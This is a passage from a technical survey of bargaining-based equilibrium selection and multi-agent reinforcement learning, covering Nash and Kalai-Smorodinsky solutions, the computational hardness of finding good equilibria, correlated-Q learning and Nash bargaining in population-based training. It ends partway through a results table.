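These replies defend maximising the Nash product as a way of dividing gains once the disagreement point is settled. They do not justify a disagreement point that came from a threat, since Mariotti's test also measures payoffs from that point. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to meet Rawls's objection by having the agents choose disagreement points as rights before they bargain, which equalises their bargaining power. It is right to focus on the disagreement point, because a designer who can justify it has a reasonable claim that the Nash solution is fair. If the designer instead bases it on whatever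 the agents could do to each other, the solution is only a forecast of what they would agree to. That forecast is still useful, because owners may withdraw agents that get much less than they could have obtained by haggling.

The table shows which axioms each criterion satisfies for two agents who can use lotteries and throw payoff away.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
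|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | Yes | With a tie-break such as leximin | Yes | Yes, but not with three or more agents |
| Symmetry | If ties go to the most equal outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of payoff units | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kalai's monotonicity | No | Yes, without the tie-break | No | No |
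| Suppes-Sen principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### When the agents cannot use lotteries

Agents sometimes have no shared signal and meet only once, so they can't mix outcomes. Even with a signal, whoever loses a coin toss may want to reopen the deal. This isn't a concern in Bach or Stravinsky, because both concerts are equilibria. Without lotteries, the set of available payoffs may be non-convex, with gaps or dents where the mixtures would have been.

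Nash's proof then fails at the step that establishes the separating line. Suppose only (4,1) and (2,2) are available, both with a product of 4. Rescaling (2,2) to (1,1) turns (4,1) into (2, 0.5), which adds up to 2.5 and so lies above the line x + y = 2. The proof excluded such points by mixing them with (1,1), which the agents can no longer do.

Symmetry also becomes ambiguous without lotteries. If the only agreements are (3,2) and (2,3), neither gives the agents equal payoffs. Xu and Yoshihara separate two requirements that Nash's symmetry axiom combined: a criterion that accepts an outcome should also accept its mirror image, and the agents should get equal payoffs. A criterion that accepts both (3,2) and (2,3) meets the first requirement but not the second.

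Maximising a product of gains can still be justified when payoff sets are not convex. Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, showed that if a criterion always picks a single outcome, gives both agents a gain, ignores payoff units and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, then it always maximises some weighted product of gains. But several outcomes may tie for the maximum, and Zhou's theorem doesn't determine which one to pick. Qin and colleagues found that ties cannot occur, whatever the weights, if the Pareto-optimal outcomes form a strictly outward-bulging curve when plotted as logarithms of gains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a separating line still works for such a curve. Some bargains between employers and workers, and between competing firms, meet this condition even though their payoff sets are not convex.

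The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction of their best payoffs, has a different problem. If only (4,1) and (2,2) are available, the best payoffs are 4 and 2, and neither outcome gives the agents equal fractions. If the agents can throw payoff away, the solution selects (2,1), even though agent 1 could get 4, or agent 2 could get 2, without reducing the other's payoff. Maximising the smaller fraction instead avoids this waste.

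Xu and Yoshihara combine the two solutions. Their rule selects the outcome with the highest product of payoffs and breaks ties by comparing each player's payoff as a fraction of that player's best payoff, choosing the outcome where the smaller fraction is highest. The outcomes (3,12), (6,6) and (9,4) all have a product of 36, so the rule selects (6,6), where the smaller fraction is 1/2 rather than 1/3. But in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky without a shared signal, B,B and S,S tie on both measures, so two agents following this rule could still go to different concerts.

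## The cost of computing the selected equilibrium

A selection criterion is useful only if someone can find the equilibrium it selects. This takes a few lines of algebra in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, but it can be computationally infeasible in larger games. The difficulty depends much more on the kind of equilibrium than on the criterion.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many individual games may still be easy.

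### Correlated equilibria in a payoff table

If the game is given as a full payoff table, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. The sum of expected payoffs is linear in them too, so standard software can find the utilitarian choice, the equilibrium that maximizes this sum, by solving a linear program in polynomial time.

To find the egalitarian choice, *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) adds one variable *r*, requires every agent's expected payoff to be at least *r*, and maximises *r*. This is again a linear program. The Nash solution maximises log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + log(*u*₂ − *d*₂), which reaches its maximum at the same point as the product of the two gains. The sum of logarithms is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and solvers can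 reach it to any desired precision. Kalai-Smorodinsky takes one linear program per agent to find that agent's best possible payoff, and one more to maximise the smallest fraction of its possible gain that any agent receives.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
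| **Agent 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each agent swerves with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 4.67. To find the best correlated equilibrium, let *a* be the probability that both swerve, *b* that only agent 1 does, and *c* that only agent 2 does. A crash has the lowest total payoff and gives the agents more reason to disobey, so its probability is zero. If agent 1 is told to swerve, it will obey if 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, which means *a* ≤ 2*b*. For agent 2, the condition is *a* ≤ 2*c*. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, *a* is at most 1/2. The total payoff is 12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c* = 9 + 3*a*, so the best choice is *a* = 1/2 and *b* = *c* = 1/4, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 5.25.

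All four criteria select this equilibrium because the game is symmetric. If agent 2's payoffs are doubled, they no longer all select the same one. The utilitarian criterion selects the equilibrium in which agent 1 always swerves, with payoffs of (2, 14). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still select the original equilibrium, which now has payoffs of (5.25, 10.5). The egalitarian criterion selects an equilibrium in which agent 1 goes straight more often and both agents expect about 6.36. Each criterion maximises a different quantity over the same polytope, so none takes much more computation than the others.

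### Nash equilibria

Without a shared signal, agents can't randomize jointly between (B,B) and (S,S), so the Nash equilibria don't form a polytope. An algorithm looking for the best Nash equilibrium may therefore have to search many separate regions.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that this search is NP-hard even in symmetric games with two agents. They start from satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "*x* or not *y*", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For a formula with *n* variables, they build a game in which each agent names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause, or else opts out. The payoffs are as follows:

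- Naming a literal pays 1 if the partner names a compatible literal and −2 if the partner names its negation.
- Naming a variable pays 2 − *n* if the partner names one of that variable's two literals, and 2 if the partner names any other literal.
- Naming a clause pays 2 − *n* if the partner names a literal in that clause, and 2 if the partner names any other literal.
- All three choices pay −2 if the partner names something other than a literal or opts out.
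- Opting out pays 1, unless both agents opt out, in which case both get 0.

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula, and both agents name each of its *n* literals with probability 1/*n*. Their literals never contradict each other, so each agent gets 1. Naming a variable instead would give (2 − *n*)/*n* + 2(*n* − 1)/*n* = 1. Every clause contains at least one of the literals, so naming a clause gives at most 1. Opting out gives exactly 1, so this is an equilibrium.

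If the assignment leaves some clause false, the partner never names a literal in that clause, so naming the clause gives a payoff of 2 and there is no equilibrium at that assignment. Agents can't skip a variable either, because naming a variable yields more than 1 when the partner names its literals with probability less than 1/*n*. Conitzer and Sandholm show that only one other equilibrium exists, in which both agents opt out and get 0.

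The best equilibrium therefore gives payoffs of (1,1) if the formula is satisfiable and (0,0) if it is not. Since (1,1) is better than (0,0) by sum, minimum, product and any other sensible measure of welfare, one proof covers every criterion. The proof also rules out approximation, because an algorithm that always found an exact equilibrium with at least 1% of the best total would decide satisfiability. The agents in this game rank the equilibria the same way, so they have nothing to bargain over, and the whole difficulty is in finding the good one.

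A shared signal removes the difficulty. In a formula with three variables and all eight clauses that contain one literal of each, every assignment violates exactly one clause. A mediator draws an assignment at random and tells each agent one of the assignment's three literals, chosen independently at random. The two literals never contradict each other, so both agents get 1 by naming them. Each agent hears only one literal, so neither knows which clause is violated. An agent that hears *x* knows that its partner heard *x* with probability 1/3 and each of the four literals of the other variables with probability 1/6. Any clause therefore contains the partner's literal with probability at least 1/3, so the expected payoff from naming a clause is at most 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1.

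### Games with many agents

A full payoff table becomes unmanageable as agents are added, since thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions. Large games usually have a shorter description. In a graphical game, for example, each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network, and in a congestion game it depends on how many others use the same roads. But the linear program still has a variable for every joint action.

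As Jiang and Leyton-Brown recount, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2008 that finding the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard for graphical games, congestion games and several other kinds of game. This is unsurprising, because finding the joint action with the largest total payoff is NP-hard in these games even if the agents would obey any order. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also found tractable cases, including symmetric games and graphical games whose network is close to a tree.

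Jiang and Leyton-Brown found a more general test for tractability, which replaces the incentive conditions with weighted adjustments to the total payoff. In chicken, the adjustment subtracts 3/4 of what each agent told to swerve would gain by going straight, counting a loss as a negative gain. If both swerve, the total is 12 and each agent could gain 1 by disobeying, so the adjusted total is 12 − 3/4 − 3/4 = 10.5. If only one swerves, the total is 9 and that agent would lose 2 by disobeying, so the adjusted total is 9 + 3/2 = 10.5. A crash has an adjusted total of 0. In any correlated equilibrium, agents told to swerve can't gain on average by disobeying, so the adjustments never lower the average total, and no correlated equilibrium has an average total above 10.5.

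The number of dual variables stays manageable even when there are too many joint actions to list. An algorithm can search over the values of these variables, repeatedly finding the joint action with the largest total payoff after they adjust it. If that step takes polynomial time, so does finding the best correlated equilibrium.

The egalitarian version works the same way, except that the algorithm also searches for a weight for each agent and maximises a weighted total. For broad classes of games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the largest total over joint actions is enough to compute both the utilitarian and the egalitarian correlated equilibrium. In one such class, the agents are arranged in a tree and each plays a separate two-agent game with every neighbour. Maximising the Nash product should be no harder in these classes. Near any point its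 logarithm behaves like a weighted sum of payoffs, so an algorithm that maximises weighted sums can be used to reach the maximum in steps.

The prices also show how much the incentive conditions lower the total payoff. In chicken, if each agent would obey even when it expected to gain up to δ by disobeying, the total could rise to 10.5 + 1.5δ, up to the 12 from always swerving. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) call this trade-off the exploitability welfare frontier and give an algorithm for computing it in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*.

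Finding some correlated equilibrium is tractable in most of these games, but finding one that is any better than the worst is NP-hard in general. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved this for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*.

Barman and Ligett's proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any joint action brings the agents' total payoff to a given target. They change the payoffs so that the agents always share the total equally, and they give each agent an extra action, called leaving. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 5. With suitable parameters, an agent that leaves alone gets 0.5 and the others get nothing. If several leave, each of them gets 0.05 and those who stay get nothing.

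Everyone leaving is an equilibrium with a total of 0.5, and it is the worst one because an agent can always get at least 0.05 by leaving. Any better equilibrium must sometimes use the original actions. Agents will stay to play them only if their average share is at least the 0.5 they could get by leaving alone, which requires a total of at least 5. Finding any better equilibrium therefore shows that the target is reachable.

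The same construction proves the egalitarian result. When everyone leaves, the worst-off agent gets 0.05, and any equilibrium with a higher minimum also has a higher total. The construction also covers the Nash product, because a product above 0.05¹⁰ requires a total above 0.5. Barman and Ligett extend their results to Pareto-optimal equilibria and to sufficiently accurate approximate ones. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds approximate correlated equilibria with nearly the largest total in games where each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output in a market.

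### Equilibria reached by learning

Many learning rules guarantee that an agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. When all agents follow such rules, their play over time approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies how many rounds the agents need to reach a good one.

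In each round, the agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the two agents' probabilities. Averaging over *T* rounds gives a mixture of *T* product distributions. In chicken, four rounds are enough to produce the best equilibrium: both agents swerve in two rounds, and then each goes straight once while the other swerves. Each agent averages 5.25. Against the same moves by its partner, an agent would also have averaged 5.25 by always going straight and 5 by always swerving, so neither agent has any regret.

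With one round, the mixture is a single product distribution, so finding the best equilibrium of this form means finding the best Nash equilibrium, which is NP-hard. If each agent has *n* actions, a mixture of *n* products can represent any joint distribution, so the linear program solves the problem. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for almost all numbers of rounds in between. For any constant ε above zero, finding a nearly optimal equilibrium is NP-hard when the number of rounds *T* is at most *n*^(1−ε) and the permitted errors shrink like a suitable power of 1/*n*.

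The proof uses cliques, groups of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. Each agent names a node, and both get about 1/2 if they name the same node or linked nodes. An agent can instead bet on a node, winning *k*/2 from its partner if the partner names it. This makes it unsafe to name any one node much more than 1/*k* of the time, so the agents must spread their choices over about *k* nodes. To keep their payoffs high, nearly all of these nodes must be linked to each other, and a small bonus for naming the same node ensures that both agents use the same group. A good Nash equilibrium therefore reveals a clique of size *k*.

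With *T* rounds, the agents can use a different part of the clique in each round, so a good equilibrium may reveal only a clique of size *k*/*T*. But even finding a clique within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the largest is NP-hard, so extra rounds don't help until *T* is close to *n*.

To cover other criteria, Anagnostides and colleagues add an option that gives both agents a tiny payoff if both choose it. Both choosing it is always an equilibrium. If the network has a large clique, there is another equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff of at least 1/2, and if all its cliques are much smaller, there is no other equilibrium. Again the utilitarian and the egalitarian look for the same equilibrium. The egalitarian proof assumes that every round has equal weight, as in ordinary no-regret learning.

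These results apply even if a central coordinator knows the whole game and chooses every round's strategies, unless it can send the agents a shared random signal. In that case, it can solve the linear program and recommend actions directly.

### Markov games

In a Markov game, the best correlated play may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma at every step. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each step's rewards count two thirds as much as those of the step before. There is only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state must use the same distribution of recommendations at every step. Under such a policy, defecting gives a higher immediate reward and changes nothing later, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A policy with memory can recommend cooperation until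 someone defects, and defection from then on. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3, which is more than the 2 an agent gets by defecting.

Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, give an algorithm for finding nearly optimal correlated equilibria with memory. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so the algorithm can't list a recommendation for each one. Instead, it keeps a set of payoff combinations for every state, which represent what the agents could get from that point on. (Correlated-Q learning, by contrast, stores a single combination for each state and joint action.)

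The algorithm starts with sets large enough to contain every possible combination of payoffs. At each iteration, it keeps a combination only if some recommendation for the current step, plus promised payoffs for the next step drawn from the current sets, would deliver it and give every agent a reason to obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, (3,3) survives because 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 3, and the threat of (0,0) after a defection makes cooperation worthwhile. The sets shrink towards exactly the combinations that equilibria can deliver. Starting with small sets doesn't work, because if they contained only (0,0), there would be no reward to promise and the algorithm would never find cooperation.

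Stopping early leaves two errors. The result's value may fall short of the best exact equilibrium's by ε, and agents may gain up to δ by disobeying. With *n* agents and a discount factor γ, the running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table and in 1/(εδ(1 − γ))^(*n*+1). The method is practical only for a few agents, but Gan and Majumdar have a faster version for games in which only a few agents move at once.

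The algorithm maximises a coordinator's reward. Setting this reward to the sum of the agents' rewards gives the utilitarian choice. The egalitarian and Nash choices should take little extra computation, since the final set for the starting state is convex and a designer can apply any of the criteria to it.

Forbidding memory makes the problem much harder. Gan and Majumdar prove that finding an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, even with two agents, at most four actions each and three steps. The tolerance δ is also necessary, because in one of their games the best equilibrium requires irrational probabilities, and every policy with rational probabilities does far worse.

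### Fairness in a model checker

*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added a fairness criterion to PRISM-games, a model checker (a program that verifies properties of a formal model). The criterion selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, so it differs from max-min.

In one example, three cars meet at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which can safely go together. A car gets 5 for crossing safely and −5 for yielding, but all get −10 if everyone yields. Payoffs for a crash range from −100 to −1,000. The equilibrium with the largest total has car 2 yield, for payoffs of (5, −5, 5). The fairest correlated equilibrium tosses a coin between that outcome and the one where only car 2 crosses, so each car expects 0. This lowers the expected total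 from 5 to 0, but max-min would select the same coin toss.

Without a shared signal, the fairness criterion does badly. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, the cars nearly always yield, and their expected payoffs are about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3. This is levelling down, since every car would be better off if car 2 simply yielded.

Another case study models users who each want to send a packet over a shared radio channel, where simultaneous attempts are more likely to fail. The total expected time is lowest when one user sends first and the others take turns. In the fairest Nash equilibrium for two users, both use the same strategy and decide at random whether to send or wait, so they sometimes collide. If they used a shared coin to decide who goes first, they could have equal expected times without the collisions.

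The table gives some of the computing times that Kwiatkowska and colleagues report for randomly generated games, in seconds.

| Game | Nash, largest total | Correlated, largest total | Correlated, smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 10 actions each | 5.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 3 agents, 4 actions each | 598.5 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| 8 agents, 2 actions each | over 30 minutes | 0.3 | over 30 minutes |

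Most of the extra computing time for fairness in the last column is probably avoidable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues encoded the highest and lowest payoffs with if-then conditions, which required a slower solver. A linear program can solve the same problem by minimising *M* − *m*, subject to every agent's payoff lying between *m* and *M*.

In games with many steps, the model checker applies the criterion separately in each state, working backwards from later states. This gives an equilibrium of the whole game, but not always the best one. Discarding a bad equilibrium in a later state may remove the threat that would have made cooperation possible earlier.

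### When the criterion affects the cost

The sum, the minimum and the logarithm of the Nash product are all concave functions of the agents' expected payoffs. Maximising any of them is manageable when the available equilibria form a convex set with a reasonably short description, as correlated equilibria do in a game given as a payoff table. If the agents must choose independently, play only a few rounds or act without memory, the set is no longer convex and the search becomes hard under every criterion. In large games, the set of correlated equilibria is still convex, but its description may be too long to work with, whichever criterion is used.

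*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for a different problem, in which a designer with a limited budget pays agents so that their equilibria satisfy a formal specification. The utilitarian and egalitarian versions of each problem it classifies are equally complex. For one common type of specification, complexity depends more on whether the designer needs some equilibrium or all equilibria to satisfy it.

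The criterion can still add some work. With two agents, using security values as the disagreement point takes one more linear program for each.

A problem can also become much harder when the quantity to be minimised contains a minimum. Liu and colleagues look for the joint strategy that gives groups of agents the least incentive to deviate together. If they measure a group's incentive by its members' average or largest gain, the running time grows exponentially only with how far the network of interactions is from a tree. If they use the smallest gain, which is the natural measure when every member has to agree to deviate, the problem is intractable even in small games. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so it may have many separate low points, and an algorithm that minimises it may have to check them all.

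## Reinforcement learning with a selection criterion built in

The linear programs for correlated equilibria need a payoff table. In a Markov game, the agents' Q-values (their estimates of long-run reward) form such a table in each state, and a learning algorithm can apply the linear programs to it.

### Correlated-Q learning

The best-known algorithm of this kind comes from Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*. Each learning step has four parts:

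1. **Observe.** The agents take joint action *a* in state *s*. The algorithm records each agent's reward *r*ᵢ and the next state *s*′.
2. **Build the game.** It puts every agent's Q-values for *s*′ into a payoff table with one cell for each joint action.
3. **Select.** It solves for the correlated equilibrium σ of this table that the criterion picks.
4. **Back up the value.** Agent *i*'s value for *s*′ is its expected payoff under σ, *V*ᵢ(*s*′) = Σ σ(*a*′) *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′). The algorithm then moves the old estimate a little way towards the new evidence:

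*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α [*r*ᵢ + γ*V*ᵢ(*s*′)].

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor.

Greenwald and Hall defined four versions, which differ only in step 3. The utilitarian and egalitarian versions apply the criteria of the same names. The republican version picks the correlated equilibrium with the largest single payoff, whichever agent gets it. In the libertarian version, each agent finds the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it.

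| Version | Choice in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Both play B | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Both play S | 2, 2 |
| Republican | Both play B | 4, 1 |
| Libertarian | Agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays S | 0, 0 |

The libertarian outcome is not an equilibrium at all, since it combines parts of two different ones.

Applying a criterion in every state can give a different result from applying it to the whole game. Suppose agent 2 must first choose whether to enter a state whose payoff table is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, or to stay out and receive 1.5 while agent 1 gets nothing. With γ = 0.9, entry under the utilitarian version is worth 3.6 to agent 1 and 0.9 to agent 2, so agent 2 stays out and the total is 1.5. Under the egalitarian version, entry is worth 1.8 to each, so agent 2 enters and the total is 3.6. The utilitarian version produces the smaller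 total here because it maximises the total only once the agents have reached a state, without accounting for how the resulting split affects their willingness to enter it.

### The grid games

Greenwald and Hall tested the four versions on small grids where two agents move at the same time, one square per step, and score by reaching a goal. If both try to enter the same square, neither moves. Grid game 3 resembles the game of chicken played over several steps.

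| Version | Average scores in grid game 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 116, 116 | 232 |
| Egalitarian | 117, 117 | 234 |
| Republican | 125, 100 | 225 |
| Libertarian | None (endless collisions) | None |

The republican version favours one agent, as intended. Tossing a coin between that outcome and its mirror image would give each agent only 112.5, so the utilitarian and egalitarian agents must sometimes have used a third outcome with a higher total. Similarly, the best correlated equilibrium in ordinary chicken has both drivers swerve half the time. The difference between 116 and 117 is presumably due to chance, since an egalitarian choice can't have a larger total than the utilitarian choice from the same set. Grid game 3 therefore shows that a poor criterion can do harm, but it doesn't make the agents choose between a higher total and a higher minimum.

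The result in grid game 2 is more surprising, because even the egalitarian version scored 51 and 100. The agents start in the two bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and share a goal in the middle of the top row, worth 100. A barrier above each corner blocks upward moves half the time. Moving to the bottom middle square avoids the barriers, but only one agent can enter it. That agent reaches the goal in three moves. Half the time, the other agent gets past its barrier on the first try, and both arrive together and score. Otherwise the game ends before the other agent arrives. The expected scores are therefore 100 and 50, and tossing a coin for the middle square would give each agent an expected score of 75.

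The egalitarian version doesn't find this coin toss because the game built from long-run values has only one equilibrium at the start state. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no penalty for collisions, reaching the goal on the third move is worth 81 at the start. If the agents have learned values from games in which agent 2 takes the middle, the start state is worth 40.5 to agent 1 and 81 to agent 2. A collision leaves them at the start state one step later, which is worth 36.5 to agent 1 and 72.9 to agent 2.

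| | Agent 2 takes the middle | Agent 2 tries the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes the middle** | 36.5, 72.9 | 81, 40.5 |
| **Agent 1 tries the barrier** | 40.5, 81 | 49.6, 58.7 |

Agent 2 does better in the middle whatever agent 1 does, because it expects to get the middle after any collision. Agent 1's best reply is to try the barrier. This pair of actions is the only equilibrium, correlated or not, so every criterion selects it. Selecting it then confirms the values that produced the table. Which agent benefits depends on what happened early in learning.

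The coin toss wouldn't last in this table even if the agents started with it. The start state would then be worth 60.75 to each agent, and a collision 54.7. An agent that lost the toss would expect only 40.5 from the barrier, so it would do better to head for the middle and cause a collision, which would lead to another toss. A policy with memory could solve this by tossing the coin once and keeping to the result. Correlated-Q learning can't do that here, because its values depend only on the agents' positions. The unequal scores are therefore not evidence against the egalitarian criterion, because it had no alternatives to choose between.

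### Shared Q-values and convergence

Step 2 requires every agent's Q-values. A central solver can collect them and send out recommendations, or each agent can keep a copy of all the Q-tables and solve the same program, provided they all break ties the same way and see the same random signal. Both arrangements are easy within one laboratory. Agents with different owners would have to reveal their rewards, and their owners may have reasons to misreport them.

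In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), agents learn without the shared tables. Each agent observes only its own actions and rewards and receives a single bit of feedback. The learning dynamics are designed to reach the Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies with the largest weighted sum of payoffs. But each agent must know its own weight in that sum, so someone still has to choose the weights.

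Even with full information, correlated-Q learning has limited convergence guarantees. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005), a longer report on the algorithm, proves that certain versions converge to a fixed equilibrium policy in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in common-interest games, where all agents want the same thing. Neither class contains a bargaining problem, so the proofs don't cover the games where a selection criterion is most needed.

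Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that changing the criterion cannot fix this problem. In their example, only one agent at a time chooses, either keeping the turn or passing it to the other. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by three quarters.

| Action | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps the turn | 1 | 0 |
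| Agent 1 sends it | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2 keeps the turn | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 sends it | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium with fixed policies has agent 1 send with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. At this equilibrium, each agent's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4 when it has the turn, so the Q-values alone don't determine these probabilities. A utilitarian rule would break the ties in the other agent's favour, so agent 1 would always send and agent 2 would always keep. But if agent 1 always sends, agent 2 expects about 5.1 from sending and only 4 from keeping. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for any game of this type, there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium, so no rule that uses only Q-values can find the right policy in both. They suggest that also keeping the state values might help, and in this example it would, because the probabilities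 can be calculated from the Q-values and state values together.

In such games, the learned values cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues interpret this as a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents use a shared clock to rotate through a list of policies and neither gains by deviating. They tested several selection rules on random games in which both agents act at once. The utilitarian version reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of them. Fixed equilibria were harder to find. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions per agent, none of the eight rules they tried, including egalitarian and republican ones, settled on one. Cycling also occurs outside artificial examples. Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, report that the egalitarian version also ends in a cycle in grid game 1.

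A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2023) proves that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with fixed policies is PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as a class of problems that most experts consider intractable. This holds for two players who take turns. Researchers still use the approach in small games. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) includes Nash-Q learning among the methods it uses on eight games. Nash-Q is a related method that solves for a Nash equilibrium in step 3, and the paper proves that it converges under certain conditions.

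### Classical learning rules in each state

Zhang and colleagues let the agents find an equilibrium by trial and error instead of solving for one in each state. The critic in their algorithm estimates each agent's Q-values for every joint action. The actor treats those values as the payoffs of a small game and applies a learning rule that game theorists developed for single payoff tables. Each agent has to observe the others' actions, but the rule doesn't require it to know their rewards.

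The learning rule determines which equilibrium the agents reach. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action. It usually picks the best reply to what the others are doing, but it occasionally makes a mistake, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. As mistakes become very rare, the agents spend nearly all their time at the equilibria that are hardest to leave by mistake.

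Another rule, from Marden and colleagues, gives each agent a mood. A content agent repeats its action except for rare experiments, and a discontent agent acts at random. After a change, an agent with reward *r* (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) becomes content with probability ε^(1−*r*), where ε is a small number. The probability that two agents become content together is therefore

ε^(1−*r*₁) × ε^(1−*r*₂) = ε^(2−(*r*₁+*r*₂)),

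which is highest for the joint action with the largest total. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, dividing all payoffs by 4 gives rewards of (1, 0.25) at B,B and (0.5, 0.5) at S,S. With ε = 0.01, both agents become content with probability 3.2% at B,B and 1% at S,S, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. In the long run, the agents play Bach.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome Pareto-optimal, but the rule maximises the sum of payoffs, so it is a utilitarian criterion and depends on the units of each agent's payoffs. Dividing each agent's payoffs by that agent's own maximum would give relative utilitarianism, under which the two equilibria tie. The outcome with the largest total may also not be an equilibrium. A third rule restricts the choice to equilibria in which no agent randomises.

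To compare the first two rules, Zhang and colleagues used a stag hunt with two stages. Each agent gets 3.75 if both choose stag at both stages, and 1 if both hunt hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning moved towards hare and the mood-based rule towards stag. Nothing else in the algorithm had changed, so the rule decided the outcome. But both agents prefer stag, so the experiment tests the choice between a high payoff and a safe one, not how the method handles a conflict of interest. The guarantees also apply only in the limit of endless learning, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how fast the agents converge.

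### Nash bargaining in population-based training

Larger games have too many states to list, but a designer can apply a criterion to a table of whole policies. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) does this with policy-space response oracles. Each player starts with one policy, often a random one. In every round, the algorithm plays all the existing policies against each other to fill in a payoff table, and a solver chooses a probability distribution over the table's cells. Each player then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that distribution and adds it to the table.

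One solver that Li and colleagues propose picks the distribution with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. It increases the logarithm of the product in small steps, and after *t* steps its distance from the maximum is at most proportional to 1/√*t*, if every deal is better than no deal. This solver does not require the chosen distribution to be an equilibrium. It uses the Nash solution to decide which opponents are worth training against. A second solver maximises the same product only among correlated or coarse correlated equilibria.

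Li and colleagues compared their solvers on Colored Trails, a game about trading chips. Two proposers each make an offer to a responder, who accepts one or neither, and the players then spend chips to move towards a flag. The researchers scored each solver by the distance between the players' results and the nearest Pareto-optimal outcome. The unrestricted Nash solver came closest, by 3 points, and five of the six best solvers used the Nash product. This is good evidence that the Nash product helps agents avoid waste. It doesn't show that the agents divided the gains fairly, because every Pareto-optimal outcome has a distance of zero, however unequal it is.

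A second set of experiments used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven items. Each player values the whole pool at 10 but doesn't know what the individual items are worth to the other. They have ten turns to agree, and both get nothing if they fail. Li and colleagues trained over 100 agents with different combinations of settings and had 129 people play against five of them for money.

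| Agent | Human's average score | Agent's average score | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
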